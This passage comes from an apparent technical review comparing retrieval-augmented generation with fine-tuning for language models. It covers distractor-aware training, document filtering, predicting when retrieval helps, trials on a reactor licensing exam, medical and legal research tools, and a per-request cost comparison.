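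Deußer and colleagues used only 150 to 200 training examples per model and LoRA adapters of rank 16. They scored answers with a measure called RePASs:

score = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E measures how well the passages support the answer's sentences, C measures how much the passages contradict them, and O is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer covers.

| Model (score from 0 to 1) | Instruction only | Three worked examples in the prompt | RAFT |
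|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Teuken, 7 billion | 0.673 | 0.662 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.666 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.659 | 0.666 | training failed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion | 0.735 | 0.702 | training failed |

RAFT raised the score of every model the team managed to train, but for Qwen, three worked examples in the prompt did just as well without training. An untrained reasoning model scored highest, mostly because it listed nearly every obligation it found (O = 0.877), although the passages supported its sentences less well than they supported the other models' (E = 0.693).

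This measure is doubtful because Qwen scored 0.657 without any passages, only 0.011 less than with them, even though its answers cited nothing and misstated obligations. A gain of 0.057 is therefore weak evidence that a model uses documents better. Coverage is more informative, since it fell from 0.301 to 0.169 without passages and rose to 0.409 after RAFT. None of these figures measures abstention, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models learned to abstain.

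The adapters mostly did not help on another kind of legal text. On questions about Australian case law, Qwen's score fell from 0.642 without an adapter to 0.581 with the one trained on the rulebooks, and Gemma 2's fell from 0.477 to 0.453. Teuken's rose from 0.559 to 0.586. Deußer and colleagues think that the adapted models had learned to give short answers like those for the rulebooks, which cover very little of a long judgment. They advise firms to create new training data for each set of regulations.

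### Training on the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues used their measure of distracting effect to test whether the choice of distractors in training matters. From 800 Natural Questions items, they built three training sets with five passages per question. The first set used the top five search results, and the second used the top five after reranking. For the third, they collected candidate passages from ordinary search, from a modified search, and from Claude, which wrote distractors deliberately, and kept the most distracting. Half of the prompts in this set had one relevant passage and four strong distractors, and the other half had five strong distractors and no relevant passage.

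The modified search is a neat trick. It subtracts the vector of the right answer a from the vector of the question q:

q′ = q − λa

Passages close to q′ tend to be about the question's subject but far from its answer. The setting λ controls how strongly the search avoids the answer, and λ = 1 worked best.

The team trained two Llama models on each set and tested them on other questions from Natural Questions and on three question sets not used in training. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

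| Test questions (% correct) | Relevant passage in the prompt | No training | Search results | Reranked results | Most distracting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | no | 12.8 | 21.0 | 19.9 | 32.0 |
| Natural Questions | yes | 56.7 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | no | 8.7 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| PopQA | yes | 61.3 | 73.2 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| TriviaQA | no | 39.8 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 68.9 |
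| TriviaQA | yes | 86.4 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| WebQA | no | 19.0 | 28.4 | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| WebQA | yes | 53.8 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

Training on the most distracting passages helped most when the prompt contained no relevant passage. When the prompt did contain one, this training did slightly worse than training on reranked results in three of the four question sets. It gave the highest overall accuracy in every set except PopQA, where the difference could be due to chance.

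The models probably didn't learn the missing facts during training, because 800 questions from one dataset can't supply the answers to three others. Their weights must have held many of the answers already. Without training, the distractors led the models to answer wrongly or abstain, and the scoring counts both as wrong. After training, the models answered from memory more often.

That is useful for questions about Wikipedia facts, which appear many times in any language model's training data. It would not help with questions about a new car's owner's manual, and it could do harm. Each training question came with its correct answer, even when no passage supported it, so the training rewarded answering and never abstaining. After training, the model still gave a wrong answer or no answer to 68% of the Natural Questions items without a relevant passage, and most of these were probably wrong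 answers.

The smaller model, with 3 billion weights, gained most from training on the most distracting passages on all four question sets. Training on search results or reranked results also helped it on Natural Questions and PopQA, but not noticeably on TriviaQA or WebQA. On TriviaQA its overall accuracy was 67.8% without this training, 67.6% after training on search results, 64.7% on reranked results and 74.5% on the most distracting passages. A third of the test prompts came from the same procedure as the distracting training set, which favours that set somewhat, but the gains on questions without a relevant passage also held in the other two thirds.

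### Whether stronger models need this training

The largest model that any of these experiments trained successfully had 8 billion weights, and most deployed systems use much larger ones. Stronger models have less to gain from this training because distractors harm them less. Strong distractors lowered the performance of the largest model that Amiraz and colleagues tested about half as much as that of the smallest ones, and some newer models in the *MUDDLE* test hardly declined at all.

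A model can still benefit from learning to ignore irrelevant documents when the distractors are convincing enough. In *Lost in the Noise*, documents written specifically to distract more than halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MultihopRAG. In the same study, Lee and colleagues tried to train this weakness out of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Their training questions came with a helpful hint, a distractor, both or neither, and they compared supervised fine-tuning with two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only correct final answers, and the other also rewarded the model for identifying the helpful source in its reasoning.

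With distractors in the prompt, the untrained model averaged 24.6 over the 11 benchmarks. An instruction to watch for noise raised this to 25.0, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 16.7. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 31.5, and adding the reward for finding the source raised it to 33.4. Lee and colleagues attribute the damage from supervised fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting. However, supervised fine-tuning raised a distilled DeepSeek model's average with distractors from only 6.3 to 14.7.

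The paper's largest reported gain is overstated. For prompts with a random document, the average rises from 35.7 untrained to a reported 55.5 after training with the combined reward. But the harmonic mean of the 11 scores listed for the trained model is about 45, so the gain is roughly 9 points, not 20.

The combined reward also did little for retrieval. On MultihopRAG, the untrained model scored 73.8 with a random document in the prompt and 29.0 with a distractor. The best training for that benchmark raised the distractor score to 32.0, recovering less than a tenth of the loss. Most of the improvement in the average came from mathematics, science and tool use.

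### Scoring documents before the model answers

Developers who use a model through a provider's interface often can't train it, but they can choose which documents to send. Using a language model to filter documents has become popular, and some systems have several "assessor" agents judge each document or debate the evidence. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this work is useful.

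The comparison used the same questions, candidate documents, answering model and number of documents in the prompt for every method, so only the selection could differ. In the simplest method, the answering model also rates each candidate's relevance from 0 to 5, and the five highest-rated candidates go into the prompt. With ten candidates, this takes ten calls for rating and one for answering.

The first of their three question sets, CONFLICTS, comes with Google results that disagree with one another. The second, RAMDocs, mixes documents about different people or things that share a name, and adds misinformation. The third pairs Natural Questions with ordinary Wikipedia search results.

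| Model (% correct, five documents) | CONFLICTS: unfiltered | CONFLICTS: rated | RAMDocs: unfiltered | RAMDocs: rated | Natural Questions: unfiltered | Natural Questions: rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 65.8 | 63.7 | 18.2 | 20.6 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 69.6 | 76.4 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 40.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.1 | 72.6 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 33.8 | 37.6 |
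| Qwen3, 8 billion | 70.0 | 73.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion | 54.4 | 57.0 | 14.0 | 14.4 | 29.4 | 33.8 |

The gains are small, averaging about 3.3 points on CONFLICTS, 1.0 on RAMDocs and 2.7 on Natural Questions. They are larger than chance would explain when results from the five models are pooled.

Making more model calls did not reliably improve accuracy. Averaging three ratings per document changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points compared with a single rating using the same instruction, because both methods selected the same documents for at least two thirds of the questions. Adding assessors that checked documents for consistency and conflicts doubled the number of calls, and accuracy was slightly higher on CONFLICTS and slightly lower on RAMDocs. Taking a vote among three answers from unfiltered documents did not help.

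Nearly all the benefit comes from choosing which documents to include, rather than from ordering them. On CONFLICTS, the gain was largest when only three documents fitted in the prompt, at 7.6 points for Mistral and 11.4 for the large Llama. With room for ten, all the documents fitted for nearly every question, and the gains fell to 1.3 and 2.1 points. Filtering may also only make up for a short list. Mistral scored 63.7% with the three best-rated documents, compared with 65.8% with the first five unfiltered ones.

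Some irrelevant documents are much easier to filter out than others. The team combined up to five passages of real evidence with five added passages for each of 500 TriviaQA questions. When the added passages came from other questions, filtering by rating raised Mistral's accuracy from 71.4% to 78.2%. When a model had written them to support a plausible wrong answer, filtering raised accuracy from 41.6% to 47.8%, or to 51.4% if the rating instruction asked about general quality instead of relevance. Even after filtering, the false passages were far more harmful.

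An ordinary reranker did about as well as a language model with much less computing. With Mistral as the answering model, the small reranker MiniLM scored highest on CONFLICTS (68.4%) and another reranker, BGE, on Natural Questions (36.2%). Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages that rerankers keep are unusually distracting, but these results suggest that the benefit of the gold documents they bring in usually outweighs this harm.

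Lee, Eo and colleagues also propose a test for developers who have no labelled answers. They rate the candidates for about 50 questions and compute the entropy of each question's ratings, where p(v) is the share of candidates with rating v:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

H is 1 bit if half of the candidates get 0 and half get 5, and 2 bits if the ratings spread evenly over four levels. A low average H means many candidates have tied ratings. When the average is below 1.1 bits and the documents are known to be ambiguous, the team suggests trying three quality ratings per document. On two new question sets, the suggested method came first on one and was 0.6 points behind single relevance ratings on the other. A single quality rating was again within about a point of three, so the recommended extra calls weren't needed.

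### Choosing how many documents to keep

Every method above sends a fixed number of documents, but questions differ in how many they need. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) measured the effect of extra passages on MuSiQue, whose questions each need two to four passages. Adding one distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on questions that need two passages and by about 14% on those that need three or four.

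They then trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, how many passages are needed to answer it. The classifier was right for about 77% of MuSiQue questions. The system could then retrieve the predicted number of passages instead of the usual five.

Retrieving only the number of passages that the classifier predicted a question would need made the answers worse. With the best search method, exact matches on MuSiQue fell from 17.7% with five passages to 16.2% with the predicted number. The classifier's mistakes weren't the main cause, because in a test with embedding search, even the correct number of passages did worse than five (12.8% against 14.1%). If a question needs two passages and the search ranks the second one fourth, retrieving only two leaves it out.

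The prediction helped when the system still retrieved five passages and a language model, Mistral Nemo with 12 billion weights, picked the predicted number of them. Exact matches rose to 19.9%, and to 20.2% when the best passages came last, next to the question. When the same model chose the number itself, the score was 17.1%, slightly below the score for sending all five.

Search quality matters far more than any of these methods. In a simulation where the retrieved list always held every gold passage, using five passages gave 48.1%, the predicted number 53.5% and the ideal number 56.4%. Removing every unneeded passage thus added about 8 points, while perfect search added about 30. The answering model was Flan-T5-XL, which is old and fairly small, and newer models would probably lose less to a few extra passages.

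### Predicting whether retrieval will help

The most drastic filter drops all the documents for some questions. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, defined the benefit of retrieval for one question as

gain = log [ (Q₁ + ε) / (Q₀ + ε) ]

where Q₁ is the quality of the answer with retrieved passages, Q₀ is its quality without them, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer that goes from 0.4 to 0.8 has a gain of 0.69, and one that goes from 0.8 to 0.4 has a gain of −0.69. The average was positive on all three of their question sets, but more than 30% of HotpotQA questions had a negative gain.

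They measured how well various signals predict the gain from retrieval by correlating predicted and actual gains. Statistics about the question's words had correlations of only about 0 to 0.1. This makes sense because the gain depends on what the search finds and what the model already has in its weights, and neither can be determined from the question alone. The search's scores for its results did slightly better, at 0.1 to 0.2. The best predictor compared the finished answers with and without retrieval and reached 0.89 on TriviaQA, but using it requires generating both answers every time.

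Their compromise, Internal Prober, predicts the quality of the answers with and without passages before the model writes either. It adds two LoRA adapters to the frozen answering model, one to process the question alone and one to process it with five passages. Each estimates an answer's quality from the model's internal state at the end of its prompt, and the two estimates give a predicted gain from using the passages. The model uses the passages only if the predicted gain is positive. The correlations between predicted and actual gain were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

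The table shows the results for Falcon 3 with 10 billion weights and keyword search. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| When the system uses retrieval | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| When Internal Prober predicts a gain | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.782 |
| Perfect choice for every question | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

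The probe closed 30% of the gap between always retrieving and a perfect choice on Natural Questions, 8% on HotpotQA and 32% on TriviaQA. The probe helped less when the search was better. When Dado and colleagues replaced keyword search with an embedding model, the probe did not improve Falcon's results on Natural Questions by two of their three quality measures.

The method still requires a search, because the probe can only run after the passages are retrieved. It suits questions that the model might answer from memory. If the question is about a manual that the model never trained on and the retrieved passages are bad, the system can only search again or abstain.

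A developer may instead want to decide once, for a whole system, whether a given retriever is worth using. The direct way is to run a set of test questions with each candidate retriever. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCast*, reduce the number of runs by measuring the answering model separately from the search. The model answers a small set of questions with no documents, with supporting passages only, and with misleading passages only. This gives the average change in score from good passages (G₊) and from bad ones (G₋). For each retriever, a program then counts the share ρ of returned passages that are supporting, which requires no answers from the model. The forecast gain is

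Δ = ρG₊ + (1 − ρ)G₋

If good passages add 40 points, bad ones subtract 10, and 70% of a retriever's passages are good, the forecast is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25 points. The system turns retrieval on if the lower end of the forecast's 95% confidence interval is above zero and the retriever ranks relevant passages clearly above others.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on 14 retriever set-ups for HotpotQA. With 32 test questions, it needed 96 answers from the model, compared with 480 for running every set-up. Its forecasts were off by 2.75 points on average, while direct estimates from the same 32 questions were off by 9.59. All 14 decisions were correct, but many were probably easy, since one ordinary embedding search added 41 points on this dataset. On a harder test of ten varied tasks, most of them about recognising emotions, the method was right on nine. Its only mistake was leaving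 out a retriever that added 6.7 points.

For questions that need several facts, the share of good passages isn't enough. If a question asks who was governor when a certain storm struck, one passage may give the storm's date and another may name the governor. A prompt with only the passage naming the governor may still lead to the right answer, but a prompt with only the date seldom will. The measured difference between the two cases was 23 to 49 points. A version of the method that tracks each passage's role made 23 of 24 decisions correctly on three sets of such questions.

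The calibration questions need labels showing which passages support the answer, and the method must be recalibrated whenever the answering model, prompt or number of passages changes. Its advantage also shrinks as more model answers are used. With 160 answers, its average error was 5.7 points, compared with 6.8 for the next best predictor. With 512, a simple score for passage quality was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 3.7 points compared with the method's 3.9.

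## Trials in specialised fields

Most of the experiments above use questions about Wikipedia facts. People in a hospital, a law firm or a power station ask narrower questions, and have their own documents and vocabulary. Retrieval works better in some trials in these fields and fine-tuning in others, depending on the training data, the documents searched, and how capable the model already was.

### The reactor operators' exam

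Until 2021, people who wanted to operate a US nuclear reactor took the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which had 50 four-option questions on reactor physics, thermodynamics and plant components. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the pass mark at 80%. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, July 2026) tested the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on 14 of these exams, which had 697 usable questions in total.

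The training material came from the NRC's public question banks. The team removed every bank question whose text matched a test question, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote a step-by-step explanation of the right answer to each of the remaining 3,577. The team then trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter to reproduce those explanations. For retrieval, a keyword search of seven volumes of Department of Energy handbooks, which the NRC recommended as preparation, put the top four passages into the prompt, up to 7,000 characters in all. The team tried splitting the handbooks into 1,000-character windows and into whole sections. The RAFT models trained on the same explanations, with the four retrieved passages in each training prompt.

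| Percentage correct (papers passed out of 14) | No retrieval | Retrieval, 1,000-character chunks | Retrieval, section chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.9 (0) | 62.3 (0) | 64.6 (0) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.6 (4) | 79.8 (8) | 77.6 (5) |
| RAFT | not tested | 77.5 (5) | 75.5 (4) |

Fine-tuning alone beat retrieval alone by at least 11 points, and using both did best, but their gains overlap. With 1,000-character chunks, fine-tuning added 23.7 points and retrieval added 10.3, while the two together added 27.8, less than their sum of 34.

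The two methods added different knowledge. The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of old exam questions with worked answers, while the search returned textbook prose. The NRC also took 40 of the 50 questions on each paper straight from its bank, modified five others and wrote only five new ones. Removing exact copies still leaves reworded versions. Hwang and colleagues checked the 124 test questions that had no exact copy in the bank and found that 93 of them resembled a training question. With those 93 dropped, the best score was 79.8%. But the check didn't cover the other 573 questions, which may also have had close variants in the training set. Some of the fine-tuning gain could therefore come from training on similar questions, as in the multi-hop benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

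Oddly, the untrained model did better on questions with a diagram, answering 71.3% of the 136 correctly but only 47.2% of those without one. After fine-tuning, the model scored 65.4% on diagram questions and 78.1% on the others. The two groups cover different topics, which may explain part of the first gap. If the format of the text questions lowered the untrained model's score, some of the gain from fine-tuning came from learning the format. Retrieval with 1,000-character chunks lowered the untrained model's score on diagram questions to 62.5%. The retrieved passages contained no figures, so many were probably irrelevant to those questions. With 136 questions, the margin of error is about eight points either way, and retrieval with section chunks did not lower the score.

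RAFT trailed plain supervised fine-tuning by about two points with both kinds of chunk. The team thinks the most likely cause is a mismatch in the training data. Gemini wrote its explanations from three passages found by embedding search, but the model being trained was given four passages found by keyword search, so an explanation could rely on a fact missing from its prompt. A simpler explanation is that search over a tidy set of handbooks returns few distractors, so the model had little to learn from RAFT. The team trained each model only once, and a two-point difference may be no larger than the variation between runs.

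On the March 2015 exam paper for boiling water reactors, the model without fine-tuning scored 48.0%, 3.7 points below its average for that reactor type, while the best fine-tuned system scored 68.0%, 11.3 points below its own average. Hard questions should have lowered both scores by similar amounts, so the more likely cause is that the training questions hardly covered the exam's topics. Hwang and colleagues warn that a deployed assistant would give no sign of such a gap.

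*RAG vs Fine-tuning* (Balaguer and others at Microsoft, 2024) also found that the gains from the two methods add up. In its case study of questions about agriculture, fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points and retrieval by about 5 more. The models tested included Llama 2 and GPT-4, so the figures are out of date.

### Learning a task and learning about a person

Fine-tuning can teach both facts about reactors and the skill of answering exam questions, and the exam trial mixes the two. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) separates facts from skill better, using personal data. It has seven tasks, such as tagging films as a particular user would. The researchers trained one adapter per task on some users' records and tested it on other users, so the adapter held no information about the people in the test. Retrieval put the four most relevant records into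 the prompt.

Combining the adapter with retrieval gave the best score on all seven tasks. The adapter alone beat retrieval alone on six of them, by 3 to 19 points. On film tagging it scored 46.8%, against 27.8% for the untrained model with retrieval. The exception was a task in which the model had to say which of two papers a researcher had cited, with only the researcher's earlier work as a clue. There the untrained model scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. The adapter raised this to 53.6%, retrieval raised it to 54.9%, and both together raised it to 71.6%. To do much better than guessing, the model needed both the adapter's training on the task and the retrieved facts about the researcher.

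Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues (2026) ran a much weaker test on three public collections of personal notes. It was a side study in *CRMA*, a paper about a fine-tuning method from their company, ModelBrew AI. For each collection, they fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100 question-answer pairs and tested it on 50 others. For retrieval, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far stronger model, which answered from the top three retrieved passages. The same Gemini model then judged which answer was better, without being told which system had written it.

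| Type of question | Number of questions | Retrieval's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up something stated in a note | 45 | 57.8% |
| Combining several statements | 45 | 58.9% |
| Imitating the owner's style | 30 | 66.7% |
| Inference, such as the owner's recurring values | 30 | 16.7% |

Retrieval won at lookup by 26 to 19, a margin that could easily be chance. Fine-tuning's 25 wins out of 30 on inference are unlikely to be chance, but it is doubtful that they reflect knowledge in the weights. TinyLlama's training loss ended between 4.91 and 5.25. If that is the usual average per token, the model typically gave the right next token a probability below 1%, so it had learned very little. The researchers had also split the notes by file, which suggests that the test questions came from files outside the training set. Fine-tuning may have won because the judge preferred TinyLlama's kind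 of answer, or because Gemini kept to its three passages. Nayudu and colleagues ran each test once and describe the result as suggestive.

### Retrieved passages that doctors checked

Answer accuracy doesn't show whether the retrieved text was any good. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had nine medical students and nine doctors in training check the text directly. The team took 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and listed the facts an adequate answer to each must contain, for a total of 1,924. A search program built for medical text retrieved 16 passages per question from research articles, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one or more of the required facts.

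Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant (28.1% for the patients' questions and 15.5% for the exam questions). For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the required facts.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) then answered each question with and without the passages, citing sources. Of the retrieved passages they cited, 41.3% were relevant for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama, about twice the share that random citing would give. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama about a quarter. Both also cited sources that the search hadn't returned, which made up 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. The team checked a sample of these sources by hand and could not find 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

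Answers got slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, a drop of 12 answers out of 200, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. These differences are uncertain because the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were false (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). For Llama, 85.3% of statements that cited an irrelevant passage were true, compared with 94.0% of those that cited a relevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 95.2% and 97.1%. For one question, about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its reply.

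The models also left out facts they would otherwise have given. When the passages lacked a required fact, Llama's score for covering that fact fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with retrieval. When the passages contained the fact and Llama cited them, the score rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller changes. A poor search can therefore make answers worse without misleading the model, because the model narrows its answer to what the search found. Yeh and Li saw an extreme form of this when an instruction-tuned Gemma model declined to answer questions it could answer from memory.

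Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. They searched with the model's own draft answer instead of the question, and they added a filter to discard passages it judged irrelevant before the model answered. The filter was a small Llama model trained on the experts' 3,200 judgments of relevance. They tested both fixes together on 2,374 new benchmark questions and 1,278 published cases from the medical journal *JAMA*.

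| Change in accuracy compared with no retrieval (points) | Benchmarks: ordinary retrieval | Benchmarks: repaired | *JAMA* cases: ordinary retrieval | *JAMA* cases: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Stronger models gained less from retrieved documents, and GPT-5.4 did best without any. This is probably because the strongest models already have textbook medicine in their weights, so passages add little and can still mislead them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a patient's records, a hospital's protocols or last month's guidelines, which are not in any model's weights and which these tests rarely cover.

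Even after the repairs, 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited in a sample of the *JAMA* cases were irrelevant. Searching with a draft answer can also mislead the search if the draft is wrong. In one child's case, the draft favoured a parvovirus infection and steered the search towards it, so the prompt didn't include the evidence for the real diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

The team's test closest to real use used 2,019 dermatology records from Yale's health system. Compared with no retrieval, Llama with 8 billion weights ranked a documented diagnosis first 8.2 points more often with ordinary retrieval and 10.5 points more often with the repaired version. Dermatologists reviewed 40 of the cases without knowing which system had produced each list. In each of the three setups, 6 of the 40 lists left out a serious or urgent diagnosis.

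### Legal research products

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy retrieval systems. In 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that tool between March and May 2024, along with Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. They put 202 questions to each tool and graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

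Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw on 33%. GPT-4, which answered without documents, hallucinated on 43%, according to the chart in *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article on the legal research site LLRX. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% because it searches only the publisher's own practice guides. GPT-4 is an imperfect baseline, since the vendors don't fully disclose which models they use or how they process the answers.

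Magesh and colleagues looked for the causes of each false answer by comparing it with the documents the tool had listed. An answer could have several causes. The last two columns of the table show each cause's share multiplied by the tool's overall hallucination rate.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI: share of hallucinations | Westlaw: share of hallucinations | Lexis+ AI: share of all questions | Westlaw: share of all questions |
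|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| The source doesn't apply (wrong court or law, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| Error in reasoning about the text | 28% | 61% | 5% | 20% |

Bad or inapplicable sources caused errors in Westlaw and Lexis+ AI about equally often. Nearly all of the additional hallucinations in Westlaw came from misreading documents that often looked relevant. In one case, it reported that a court had recognised players' ownership of what they made in the game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the game's maker. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which makes at least one error more likely.

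The questions were deliberately hard, so these rates don't estimate how often a lawyer would encounter hallucinations in ordinary work. The rates are also old, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study because it appears to have tested earlier versions of the products.

### Vocabulary, coverage and documents that change

Specialist vocabulary makes searching harder because terms that look alike can have different meanings. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude". Training the search program on the field's own text doesn't reliably solve this. Kim and colleagues found that neither an embedding model trained on searches of medical literature nor a general-purpose one was consistently better. MedGemma, a medically adapted answering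 model, also behaved like general models of similar accuracy. Rewriting the query helped more, probably because a draft answer contains the terms a useful passage would contain.

Technical manuals pose another problem because much of their content is in tables and diagrams. Sobhan and Haque (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used language models to turn these into sentences before indexing. They also trained a reranker with the RAFT recipe, mostly on technical documents but also on general text such as fiction. Their system scored 94% and 96% for faithfulness with two automatic graders, but faithfulness measures whether the passages support the answer, not whether the answer is right. The wrong passages in the reranker's training examples were random chunks, which are much easier to reject than distractors.

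How well pretraining covers a field affects both retrieval and fine-tuning. Reactor operation is documented mainly in regulatory filings, vendor manuals and company procedures, many of them private, and Gemma 4 began the licensing exam only 27 points above chance. Medicine is covered far better, and GPT-5.4 had nothing to gain from standard medical texts. But a model can't always use a text it was trained on. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that retrieval from a 6.4-billion-weight model's own pretraining data still raised its exam scores, more in science and engineering than in the humanities. A small model may therefore need retrieval even for common knowledge, while a large one needs it mainly for documents its developers never had.

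A single case study can't separate the effect of the field from the effect of the team's choices. Kim and colleagues found that changing the document collection could reverse the result. With Wikipedia alone or medical references alone, even the repaired system did worse than no retrieval on the *JAMA* cases, and only the combined collection helped on every type of question. In the reactor trial, section chunks suited the untrained model and 1,000-character chunks suited the fine-tuned one. A team that chose its chunks before fine-tuning and kept them would have passed five papers instead of eight. Most teams test one collection with a handful of settings, so a lead of a few points in one field is weak evidence about another.

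The choice between retrieval and fine-tuning also depends on how often the documents change. Pesticide registrations, local policies and pest alerts go out of date, as *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) points out, which favours retrieval. Reactor physics hardly changes, so it is well suited to fine-tuning.

Retrieval handles changing information well only if someone removes or marks the old documents. Legal databases have to keep overruled decisions because lawyers still need them. Lexis+ AI described one California precedent as good law and cited as support the case that had overturned it. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and Magesh and colleagues never saw its tool cite an overruled case. But several of its answers repeated points from such cases without citing them, so the lawyer would not see a flag.

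## Comparing the costs

Sturm and colleagues compared the accuracy and cost of retrieval and fine-tuning at BMW. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and two Llama models, with 70 billion and 3 billion weights. They ran each model unadapted, with fine-tuning, with retrieval, and with both.

Besides the car manuals, they used 3,456 internal tickets about vehicle defects, for which they report results only from the OpenAI models. The tickets average 393 tokens and consist largely of part numbers, error codes and clipped notes. GPT-4o marked 16% of the words in the tickets as unusual, compared with 1% in the manuals. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and graded the answers, so the grades may favour its own phrasing.

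### The cost of one request

Providers charge by the token, with one price for input (p_in) and a higher one for output (p_out). Slightly simplified, the study's formulas for one request are

unadapted: (t + q) × p_in + a × p_out

retrieval: E/N + (t + q + k × c) × p_in + a × p_out

fine-tuned: F/N + h/n + (t + q) × p_in + a × p_out

Here t, q and a are the numbers of tokens in the instruction template, the question and the answer, and k is the number of retrieved chunks, each c tokens long. E is the one-off cost of embedding the collection, F is the cost of training, and N is the number of requests the system answers before someone rebuilds it. A provider may also charge h per hour to host a fine-tuned model, split across the n requests in that hour. The combined version has all of these costs. The study assumes search is free.

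Retrieving k passages of c tokens each adds the cost of k × c tokens to every prompt, regardless of traffic. Most of a fine-tuned model's cost is fixed, so its average cost per request falls as traffic grows.

In mid-2025, Microsoft's cloud service charged $2.75 per million input tokens and $11 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, whether or not it was fine-tuned. The costs below are based on these prices and the study's token counts for the manuals.

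| GPT-4o on the manuals | Input tokens | Output tokens | Token cost per request | Fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 319 | 166 | $0.0027 | none |
| Fine-tuned | 319 | 26 | $0.0012 | $13.03 for training, $1.70 an hour for hosting |
| Retrieval | 1,439 | 55 | $0.0046 | $0.02 for embedding |
| Both | 1,439 | 21 | $0.0042 | all of these |

Training on 13,936 question-answer pairs of 34 tokens each costs $13.03, at $27.50 per million tokens. Sturm and colleagues assume that the company rebuilds the system every seven days, which spreads this cost over 168 hours and adds about $0.08 an hour. Hosting and training together then cost $1.78 an hour. Each request costs $0.0034 less with fine-tuning than with retrieval, so the two methods cost the same at 1.78 / 0.0034, or about 520 requests an hour (nearly 88,000 a week). Below that level, retrieval is cheaper.

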